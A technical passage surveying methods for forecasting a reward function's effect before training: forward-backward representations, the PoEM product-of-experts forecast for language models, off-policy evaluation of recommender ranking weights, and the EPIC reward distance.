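$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^{+}) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s^{+})$$

Here $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers that labels a policy $\pi_z$. To get the value of that policy under a reward $r$, multiply both sides by $r(s^{+})$ and sum over the states:

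$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\sum_{s^{+}}B(s^{+})\,r(s^{+})$$

The sum on the right reduces the reward to $d$ numbers. The method sets the policy's label $z$ equal to this sum and defines $\pi_z$ as the policy that always takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. If the approximation were exact, $\pi_z$ would be optimal for the reward that produced $z$.

Training needs only records of which state followed which action, with no rewards. The algorithm adjusts $F$ and $B$ until the visits predicted from one state agree with the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits predicted from there. To evaluate a candidate reward, the designer scores the stored states and averages $B(s^{+})\,r(s^{+})$ over them to get $z$, which gives a policy and a forecast of its return without further training. When an average replaces the sum, $F$ and $B$ predict visits relative to how common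 each state is in the records. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, and *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) calls the resulting systems behavioral foundation models. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one advantage of forward-backward methods is that they need no secondary objective to learn the features.

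A summary of $d$ numbers cannot capture everything about a reward. Two candidate rewards that differ only in what $B$ leaves out get the same $z$, so the method predicts the same policy and the same return for both. Even when $z$ is informative, it may not give the best policy in the family. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) therefore adds a search among the policies $\pi_z$ once the reward is known, and reports better results on a simulated humanoid than an earlier forward-backward method. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that biased value estimates can reduce the learned policy to imitating its training data, and that more expressive networks for $F$ and $B$ improved both the estimates and the policies.

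All of these methods assume that only the reward changes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also changed how the environment responds to actions, using a grid world. Ordinary successor features, even when given the true reward weights, predicted values with substantially larger errors than a version that also accounted for the new dynamics. A library of policies trained on one robot therefore may not reliably predict how a heavier robot would perform under the same reward.

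*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) studied reuse without new data, mostly in grid worlds. Its system retrieves old policies that match a description of the task and combines their stored action values. When only the immediate reward counted, the combined policies could match and sometimes beat policies trained from scratch. Performance fell when the agent had to plan several steps ahead. An old policy's value for an action is the return expected if that same policy also makes every later choice, so adding the values from several policies does not give the value of any single plan.

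In theory, a language model that answers a prompt once can avoid this problem, because the whole response can count as a single action with a single reward.

### The product of old policies

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, forecast the policy that training on a new reward would produce. PoEM (product of experts mixing) needs a set of experts, which are copies of one reference policy trained on different rewards. The rule follows from the closed-form solution for training with a KL penalty, in which the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. For expert $k$, trained on reward $r_k$, taking logarithms gives

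$$\ell_k(x,y) \;=\; \log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_k(x)$$

The log-ratio $\ell_k$ measures how much more likely training has made a response. Now let the new reward be a weighted sum of the old ones, $r_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \alpha_k r_k$. Then $r_{\text{new}}/\beta$ equals $\sum_k \alpha_k \ell_k$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term disappears when the probabilities for that prompt are scaled to add up to one. Putting the sum into the closed-form solution gives

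$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

The forecast no longer includes the rewards and uses only probabilities that the existing models can compute. If one expert makes a response three times as likely as the reference policy does and another makes it half as likely, giving both experts a weight of 1 multiplies the response's reference probability by 1.5 before rescaling.

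We can check this with the headings example. The reference policy used headings 10% of the time, and training with $\beta = 1$ raised the rate to 23%. Doubling the reward should have the same effect as halving $\beta$, which raised the rate to 45%. With a single expert and $\alpha = 2$, headings get $0.1 \times (0.232/0.1)^2 \approx 0.54$ and prose gets $0.9 \times (0.768/0.9)^2 \approx 0.66$. These rescale to 45% and 55%.

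The formula applies to whole responses, but a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PoEM applies the same weighted product to the next-token probabilities, which is easy to compute but not equivalent. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) notes that policies can favor the same next token but different continuations, so even perfect experts can produce a biased combination. The same planning problem arose in the grid worlds. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap between the token-level and whole-response products for three combined rewards, each at two settings. The gap grew with the number of experts. Correcting it barely changed the reward, and in all six cases the corrected distribution was further from the trained policy than PoEM's. Their test covered responses of only 96 tokens, so the results could differ for a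 long chain of reasoning.

### Finding the weights from a small sample

A designer who is deciding how to weight helpfulness against brevity knows the weights $\alpha_k$ already. For a new reward with no such formula, PoEM estimates them. The designer samples several responses to each of a few hundred prompts, from the reference policy or from the experts, and scores them with the new reward. PoEM then looks for the weights whose combined log-ratios best reproduce the scores:

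$$\hat\alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{x,y}\Big(\tilde r(x,y) - \beta\sum_k\alpha_k\,\tilde\ell_k(x,y)\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k\alpha_k^2$$

The tilde means that PoEM has subtracted the average over all responses to the same prompt. This removes any bonus that every response to a prompt receives, which cannot change which response the policy prefers. The last term discourages extreme weights. If the old reward functions are still available, the designer can fit the new reward to their scores instead.

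Hamidieh and colleagues point out that PoEM is similar to successor features, where a regression also finds the weights of a new reward. But in PoEM the features are the changes that earlier training made to the model, so nobody has to design them.

The sample can be small. For the experts trained on simple text rewards, 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as 323 prompts. With 25 prompts, the weights were less accurate, and the predictions recovered 18 to 26 percentage points less of the reward gain.

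Before generating any text, PoEM also checks whether the experts are suited to the new reward. It sets aside some of the prompts, fits the weights on the rest, and calculates a coverage score on the prompts it set aside:

$$\text{Coverage} = 1 - \frac{\sum\big(\tilde r - \beta\sum_k\hat\alpha_k\tilde\ell_k\big)^2}{\sum \tilde r^{\,2}}$$

Coverage is the share of the variation in reward, among responses to the same prompt, that the experts' log-ratios explain. A coverage of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the fit is no better than predicting the same reward for every response to a prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues recommend using the forecast when coverage is high and training a new expert otherwise.

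### Forecasts for combined rewards

Most of the experts were copies of Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters. One set was trained with GRPO on 20 programmatic rewards, which are simple formulas for properties of a text such as its vocabulary diversity, formality or readability. A second set was trained with DPO on the same 20 rewards. Other sets were trained with PPO on reward models: four that do well on the RewardBench benchmark, a pair for helpfulness and harmlessness, ten from different groups, and five from a single family. For each forecast, the researchers also had a policy trained on the target reward itself.

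The clearest result comes from mathematics problems. One expert was rewarded for correct answers and the other for short responses, and the targets were three mixtures of the two rewards. For every mixture, PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The better of the two experts could be off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. A designer could have seen the tradeoff between accuracy and length before training on any mixture. However, the experimenters supplied the true weights, so this test doesn't check the regression. Accuracy and length were also already part of the rewards.

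Savings in this situation can be large. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that training separately for every set of preferences takes far more runs than training once per objective, because there are usually far more sets of preferences than objectives. A concurrent method, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), also combines reward-specific policies so that a user can choose the tradeoff after training. But a team that wants to compare three unrelated rewards once would gain nothing by first training 20 experts.

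For the larger sets, the researchers measured how much PoEM recovered of the reward gain from real training. An error of 0 means PoEM's average reward equals the trained policy's, and an error of 1 means it is as far off as the untrained reference policy's. They also divided the KL divergence from the trained policy to PoEM by the divergence from the trained policy to the reference policy, so a value below 1 means PoEM is closer to the trained policy than the reference policy is. The table gives medians.

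| Experts | Combined rewards tested | Error, fitted weights | Error, true weights | Error of a second training run | Relative KL, true weights | Closer than the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programmatic rewards, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 programmatic rewards, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| Four RewardBench models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
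| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

A second training run with a different random seed doesn't reproduce the first exactly, and the difference gives a baseline for PoEM's errors. With the GRPO experts, the researchers repeated the training for nine of the combined rewards. PoEM's median error on those nine equalled that of the second run, although the second run was closer in six cases. Using the expert with the largest weight did about as well as PoEM on reward in this set, so the better evidence for PoEM there is how closely it matched the trained policy's behaviour.

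DPO learned from fixed pairs of responses, whereas GRPO and PPO trained on the model's own current output. Forecasts from the DPO experts would have roughly predicted the trained policy's reward, but the text they produced was usually no closer to the trained policy's text than the reference policy's text was. A designer would have had little reason to trust measurements of anything other than reward on that text.

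The programmatic rewards also needed a correction to the formula. In the GRPO and DPO recipes used there, the scale of the reward doesn't matter, so training moves the policy about equally far whichever reward it uses. When PoEM averages several experts whose changes have little in common, the changes partly cancel and the predicted change is too small. PoEM therefore multiplies the combined log-ratio by a factor calculated from the experts alone, which is 2 for four unrelated experts of equal strength and weight. This requires no new training, but the need for a correction shows that a forecast can get the direction of the policy's change right and its size wrong when real training departs from the objective in the theory.

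### Rewards outside the library

A new reward is rarely a weighted sum of old ones, but PoEM can still work if the new policy is close to a combination of the old policies. This seems to happen more often than one would expect from the rewards alone. Hamidieh and colleagues held out each of the ten experts trained on different groups' reward models and tried to reconstruct it from the other nine. The other rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in the held-out reward, while the other log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in the held-out log-ratio. They suggest this may be because the reference policy has only a few directions that are easy to amplify, so different rewards strengthen similar behaviors.

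The most practical test of PoEM used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which takes a lot of compute to train against because it has to score every response. PoEM combined five experts trained on smaller reward models of the same family and used the large model only to score the calibration sample. It recovered the full reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. But the smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data as the large one. With nine experts trained on other groups' reward models, PoEM recovered only 60% of the gain, compared with 70% from sampling 16 responses from the reference policy and keeping the one that the large model scored highest.

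The broader test held out each expert in three sets, one at a time, for 50 forecasts in all. Forecasts were better when coverage was high. With the GRPO experts, the median forecast recovered 55% of the reward gain when coverage was high and 22% when it was low. The figures were 69% and 29% for the DPO experts, and 60% and 43% for the ten reward models. Three of the 23 high-coverage forecasts failed, all with DPO experts, compared with 15 of the 27 low-coverage forecasts.

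A forecast counted as "failed" only if it recovered less than half of the gain and also ended no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. This lenient test is a reasonable way to screen out useless forecasts, but choosing a reward requires ranking the candidates. If PoEM recovers 70% of the gain for one candidate and 45% for another, it may rank the wrong one first. With the ten reward models, weighting all the experts equally recovered a median of 50% of the gain, compared with 56% for the fitted weights, so the regression added only a little.

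The cutoff for high coverage doesn't transfer between sets either. For the programmatic rewards it was 0.3, which the researchers took from earlier tests of the same experts. None of the ten reward models reached 0.3 on the version of the score used there, so the researchers counted the upper half as covered. For the four RewardBench models, coverage was below 0.12 for every held-out reward, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. Those reward models largely agree with one another, which may make the experts useful even when the score is low. A designer with a new library would have to train on a few held-out rewards to learn what counts as high coverage.

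### What the calibration sample can miss

Hamidieh and colleagues tested only small models and fairly short training runs. They did not test whether experts trained on one set of prompts can be used to predict the results of training on another. PoEM also assumes a shared reference policy and a KL penalty, and many real training runs omit the penalty or stop before reaching the optimum.

A rare response with a very high reward can make the forecast badly wrong without lowering coverage at all. Suppose the log-ratios fit the new reward perfectly except for one trick, which earns 10 points more than the fit predicts, and that PoEM's policy uses the trick once in 10,000 responses. With $\beta = 1$, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the ideal policy for the new reward uses it 69% of the time. If the trick is equally rare in the calibration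 sample, a sample of 1,292 responses, the number behind the fitted weights for the programmatic rewards, has an 88% chance of containing no example of it. Coverage would then be perfect and the forecast would show a well-behaved model. Real training samples far more responses and is more likely to find the trick. (The numbers are invented, but Hamidieh and colleagues describe this case in their analysis of the error.)

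They think a preview would be most useful if it showed effects that the reward doesn't measure, such as a change in an unrelated skill. They have not tested whether PoEM predicts such effects.

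## Estimating a candidate's score from logged decisions

PoEM has to predict which policy a new reward would produce. The engineers who run a recommender system can often skip that step. A video app typically has models that predict how a user will respond to each video, such as the chance of a click, a share or a long view. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the videos with the highest totals:

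$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k a_k\, f_k(u,i)$$

Here $f_k(u,i)$ is the prediction for signal $k$ if user $u$ sees video $i$, and $a_k$ is the weight on that signal. The total works as the reward for showing the video, so each list of weights (a weighting) is a candidate reward.

Suppose one video has a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share, while another has 10% and 5%. If clicks and shares both count 1, the first video leads by 0.31 to 0.15. If a share counts 10, the second leads by 0.6 to 0.4. The new weights change the ranking immediately because the prediction models don't need retraining. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* that public accounts describe Facebook and TikTok as ranking content by weighted predictions like these, and that Twitter has published its exact weights.

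The designer still has to measure how a weighting affects the evaluation metric, which is often user retention. The usual method is an A/B test, which gives the old and new weightings to random groups of users and compares the results. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls this the gold standard, but each candidate weighting needs its own users and its own waiting time. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) says that new weights often take weeks to months to go from idea to launch.

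Supporters of off-policy evaluation argue that a platform can vary the weights at random once, log the results, and use them to estimate the metric for thousands of other weightings. The log records real users, so the method needs no simulator. It also suits slow metrics, because the platform waits for results only once, whereas with ORSO it would have to wait after every burst of training.

### Reweighting the log

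Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from decisions that an old policy made. The basic method, inverse-propensity weighting, counts each logged outcome more heavily if the new policy is likelier than the old one to take the logged action:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}$$

In decision $i$, the system knew $x_i$ about the user and took action $a_i$, and $F_i$ is the resulting value of the evaluation metric. The old policy is $\pi_0$ and the new one is $\pi$. Actions appear in the log in proportion to their probability under the old policy. Multiplying each $F_i$ by $\pi/\pi_0$ reweights the actions to match their probability under the new policy, so the estimate is right on average.

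Suppose an app picks one of three weightings at random for each visit. One favours clicks, one favours shares and one is mixed. The old policy uses them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, and the new policy would use them 10%, 70% and 20% of the time. The metric is whether the user returns the next day. (The figures are invented.)

| Visit | Weighting used | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Returned? | Ratio × outcome |
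|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicks | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | Yes (1) | 0.2 |
| 2 | Clicks | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | No (0) | 0 |
| 3 | Mixed | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | Yes (1) | 0.5 |
| 4 | Shares | 10% | 70% | 7 | Yes (1) | 7 |

The last column adds up to 7.7, and dividing by four gives an estimated return rate of 193%, which is impossible. If the fourth user had not returned, the estimate would have been 17.5%. In a log of a million visits, about a tenth would use the shares weighting, and these errors would average out. In a small log, one visit with a large ratio can determine the result.

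A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of visits. This self-normalised estimate is 7.7/7.9, or 97%, which is a possible value. But it would fall to 9% if the fourth user had stayed away, so it still depends mostly on one person. Capping large ratios also reduces the noise, but *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) points out that it can bias the estimate.

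Researchers are still improving these estimators. In *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) subtract a fixed baseline from every outcome before weighting it and add the baseline back at the end. They prove that, in a large enough log, the best baseline gives an error no larger than self-normalisation's. The advantage can be negligible if the old and new policies are similar, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

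*Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) combines three estimators into one. One of them, the doubly robust estimator, predicts outcomes with a model and uses the log to correct the model's errors. On data from the online shop Zozotown, the combined estimate had a confidence interval 47% as wide as that of the best single estimator. The shop had also run the new policy, and the combined estimate was close to the actual result.

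### Why the old policy must act partly at random

If the old policy always uses the same weighting, its log contains no evidence about other weightings, just as the fast delivery robot's log contained no evidence about careful driving.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) derives the error in inverse-propensity weighting when the new policy takes actions that were never tried in the logs. The method in effect gives those actions an outcome of zero. If outcomes are positive, the estimate is too low by whatever the new policy would have earned from them.

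If outcomes are negative, the estimate is too high. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, outcomes range from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time, each with an outcome of −1. The estimate leaves out the −0.6 these actions contribute, so it scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. More data from the old policy would not help. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies: forbidding untried actions, filling in their outcomes with a model's predictions, and considering only policies that rarely take them. They found the third particularly effective.

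### ShareChat's search for better weights

Jeunen and colleagues, most of them at the social media company ShareChat, used off-policy evaluation to choose weights for two short-video platforms, each with over 160 million monthly users. The models predicted nine signals, including likes, shares and the end of a session. The researchers treated the list of weights as a single action and looked for the list that would most improve a North Star metric, the long-term result the company cares about most, such as retention or growth.

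Weights can take any value, so the exact list of weights being considered almost never appears in the log. The researchers therefore estimate the result for a normal distribution of lists centred on it, with width $\sigma$. Users whose logged weights were close to the centre get large ratios. If $\sigma$ is small, only a few users have much influence on the estimate, so it is noisy. A large $\sigma$ biases the estimate by including users who had quite different weights.

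They recommend drawing the logged weights from a normal distribution around the current ones, although many companies draw them uniformly from a fixed range. With eight weights, only about a sixth of uniform draws keep every weight within the middle 80% of its range, so most have at least one weight near an edge. A uniform range also leaves everything outside it untried. A search that maximises the self-normalised estimate can then move towards the edge, where the sum of the ratios shrinks and the estimate rises even if the candidate is no better.

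### Maximising a lower bound

Even with a good log, searching for the highest estimate favours weightings that were lucky in the data. Jeunen and colleagues therefore maximise a pessimistic lower bound, the bottom end of a confidence interval:

$$\hat V(\pi) - 1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\,/\,N}$$

where $N$ is the number of logged decisions and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ measures how much their weighted outcomes vary. If one weighting has an estimated return rate of 62%, give or take 20 points, its lower bound is 42%. Another with an estimate of 58%, give or take 3 points, has a lower bound of 55% and wins.

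This is useful only if the interval is honest. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the standard formula assumes a large sample, and a log of thousands of decisions can behave like a small one when a few ratios are very large. The researchers therefore replace $N$ with a smaller number:

$$\tilde N = 1 + N\,\frac{\mathrm{ESS}-1}{\mathrm{ESS}}, \qquad \mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j|F_j|}{\max_i w_i|F_i|}$$

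The effective sample size (ESS) estimates how many decisions made by the new policy would be as informative as the log. In the example with four visits, ESS is 7.7/7, or 1.1, so $\tilde N$ is about 1.4 and the interval becomes about five times as wide. If every decision contributes equally, ESS equals $N$ and the interval does not change.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with five weights, where they knew the true values. With samples of up to about 10,000, the standard intervals contained the true value less than the intended 95% of the time. The best correction reached 95% with, on average, a sixtieth as many samples, without making the intervals much too wide.

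The correction can't account for a large ratio that is missing from the log. If two of the four visits had used the clicks weighting and the other two the mixed one, the largest ratio would have been 0.5. The estimate would have looked fairly precise, even though the log contained no evidence about 70% of the new policy's choices. One warning sign would have been the average ratio of 0.35, since the average should be close to 1 in a large log.

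### What happened on the two platforms

The researchers built the log by randomising the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks. They first used retained users as the metric. The new weights looked better than the logged ones, but the interval was so wide that it included a 300% increase, which no change to a ranking could plausibly cause.

They then used a learnt reward, a metric fitted to past A/B tests to detect changes in the North Star more reliably. With $\sigma$ at about 0.1, the improvement was statistically significant and justified an A/B test against the production weights, which had already been tuned by hand several times. The table gives 95% intervals for the change in each metric after 14 days.

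| Metric | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users who returned the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, so the method improved the metric it was designed to improve. Retention clearly rose only on platform B, where each video feed had its own weights. An improvement in the learnt reward is good evidence of long-term growth only if the two remain as closely related as they were in the past tests. Each platform tested only one new set of weights, so the results don't show whether the estimates would have ranked several candidates correctly.

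### Later systems at YouTube and Pinterest

*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checks the forecasts more broadly, against 100 past A/B tests. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows pairs of randomly chosen videos in prominent positions. To score a candidate weighting, ACT takes the video in each pair that the weighting would rank higher and averages their outcomes. Across the 100 tests, these estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes in the metric.

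YouTube uses ACT to find the smallest weights that keep secondary metrics above a minimum, and can repeat the search daily. In one test, a model change lowered a secondary metric by 13.4% with fixed weights and by 2.25% with ACT.

Pinterest's advertising system chooses weights separately for each request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues learned a policy for doing this from serving logs, and it raised the click-through rate by 9.7% on the treated part of the traffic (*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, 2025).

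Zhou and colleagues built a similar system for Pinterest's home feed and compared its forecasts with A/B tests. The system varies two weights, one on saving a post and one on viewing related posts. Each weight has seven possible values, which gives 49 combinations. For 1.25% of requests, the system picks a combination at random, with equal probability, so the self-normalised estimate is the average outcome over those requests where the random choice matched the new policy's choice.

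They used this estimate to select three policies for live tests on all users, and ran a second set of tests with different settings for different groups of users. The table gives the change in saves.

| Policy | All users, forecast | All users, actual | Least active group, forecast | Least active group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +2.77% | +2.26% | +4.87% | +1.70% |
| Balanced | +1.46% | +1.35% | +3.12% | −1.42% |
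| Favours related posts | +0.31% | +0.66% | +0.70% | −2.44% |

Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 for all users and 0.929 for the least active group, but each comes from only three policies. The forecasts ranked the policies correctly in both cases. For the least active group, they predicted that all three would increase saves, but two reduced them. A designer using these forecasts could have picked the best of the three but would have wrongly expected the other two to improve on the existing weights.

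These forecasts also cover only what happens right after a request. Zhou and colleagues say their method doesn't capture later effects such as retention. Even a log with a longer follow-up could miss some effects of a permanent change, for example if video creators start making whatever the new weights favour.

### Agents that need retraining

The method needs the new policy's probability of taking each logged action. An engineer can calculate these probabilities for a ranking formula as soon as someone proposes the weights. But a robot that has to learn from a new reward must be trained before anyone can know them, and the forecast was meant to avoid that training. Some recommender systems have the same problem. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that learned by reinforcement learning,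 and its developers could use off-policy evaluation only after they had trained it.

ShareChat treated the reward weights as the action, and could try different weights on 4.5 million users because changing them required no training. If a designer did the same with an agent that must be trained on each reward, every entry in the log would require a complete training run.

If an agent takes many actions before the outcome is known, the ratio for the whole attempt is the product of the ratios at every step, which can be very large even when the two policies are similar. For example, if the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in an attempt, the ratio is almost 14,000 after 100 steps. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, left this estimator out of their tests on 1,000-step robot tasks because its variance grows exponentially.

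They tried three alternatives on those tasks, and none was the most accurate on all of them. On a simulated ant, the average error ranged from 15.8 for the doubly robust estimator to 46.6 for one that learns the policy's expected returns from the log. Deshmukh and colleagues propose training policies to be easier to evaluate. This gave a lower error than the best alternative on two of the three tasks, but it still requires training a policy on each reward.

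Language models trained with a KL penalty are a partial exception. The ratio between the ideal new policy and the reference policy has the closed form $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, so a designer can estimate it from scored samples before any training.

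## Comparing reward functions without running a policy

A fourth approach measures how close each candidate is to a reward function that the designer already trusts, without using any policy.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, argue that comparing rewards directly is also a better test than the usual "rollout method", which involves training a policy on the reward and examining its behaviour. The rollout method can reject a good reward because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it. It can also accept a bad reward because it tests the reward in only one environment. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and its behaviour looks correct. If something blocks the way to A after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred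 state. Comparing the two rankings would have exposed the mistake before any training.

### Different rewards with the same best policy

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because rewards that look very different can have the same best policy. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Potential shaping also preserves the best policy, though less obviously. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If states near a door have a higher potential, a robot tends to get a bonus for approaching the door and a penalty for moving away.

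Over a whole run, the additions cancel out:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each later state's potential is added once, when the agent arrives, and subtracted once, when it takes the next step. These cancel, leaving only the starting state's potential. Every policy that starts there loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that no other kind of addition to the reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

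### EPIC

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, ignores both kinds of change. It first converts each reward to a standard form, a step called canonicalisation:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions picked independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for a step out of $s$ and adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for a step out of $s'$. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both the reward for this transition and the average that the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The effects of changing the potential of $s'$ also cancel. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

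EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so scale doesn't affect the distance either.

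Take a robot that is either outside or at its charging dock, and that can stay or move at every step. The first reward, "presence", pays 1 for every step that ends at the dock. The second, "arrival", pays 2 for entering the dock and charges 2 for leaving it. The third, "movement", pays 1 for every move. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and all states equally likely, the rewards before and after canonicalisation are:

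| Step | Presence | Arrival | Movement | Presence, converted | Arrival, converted | Movement, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, stays | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Outside to dock | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dock to outside | 0 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dock, stays | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

For instance, "arrival" gives zero reward for staying at the dock. The average reward for a step out of the dock is −1 and the overall average is 0, so the converted value is $0 + 0.5\times(-1) - (-1) - 0 = 0.5$.

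Before canonicalisation, the "presence" and "arrival" rewards have a correlation of 0.71, which would give a distance of 0.38. After canonicalisation they are identical, because "arrival" is "presence" shaped by a potential of 2 at the dock. The best policy under both rewards goes to the dock and stays there. "Movement" is uncorrelated with either, and its best policy shuttles back and forth.

### From distance to regret

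Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much a designer can lose. Let $\pi_A^{*}$ and $\pi_B^{*}$ be the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_{R_A}$ be the return measured by $R_A$. Then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^{*}) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^{*}) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The left side is the regret from optimising $R_B$ when $R_A$ is what matters. $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards. $K$ must be large enough that neither policy ever makes a transition with more than $K$ times its probability in the coverage distribution. The bound applies to any environment with the same states and actions, provided $K$ is large enough for the policies there.

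The bound is usually very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K = 1$ and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2 = 0.5$, it equals 800 times the distance. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.125. With $K = 10$, the distance has to be below 0.0125. A large distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad, because in an environment where the agent's actions have no effect, every policy does equally well whatever the reward.

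The experiments show how useful the distance is better than the bound does. In the PointMaze task, a simulated ball must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data: one from numerical labels, one from preferences between attempts, and two from demonstrations. They designed a fifth, called Mirage, to make the distance misleading. They trained new policies on each reward in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved, where a policy from the first maze runs into the wall. The returns are measured by the true reward and averaged over nine seeds. Values nearer zero are better.

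| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, random and expert behaviour | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
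| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even when the wall moved. It did not rank the good ones correctly in the second maze, where the true reward did worst of the top three. The gaps among those three are small, but a designer often has to choose among several decent candidates.

Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An agent that acts at random rarely gets there, so a designer who had sampled only random behaviour would have preferred Mirage to all four learned rewards. Adding expert behaviour to the sample revealed this difference, because the expert gets past the wall and the random actions then take the ball away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a coverage distribution that includes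 as many plausible transitions as possible.

### Leaving out impossible transitions

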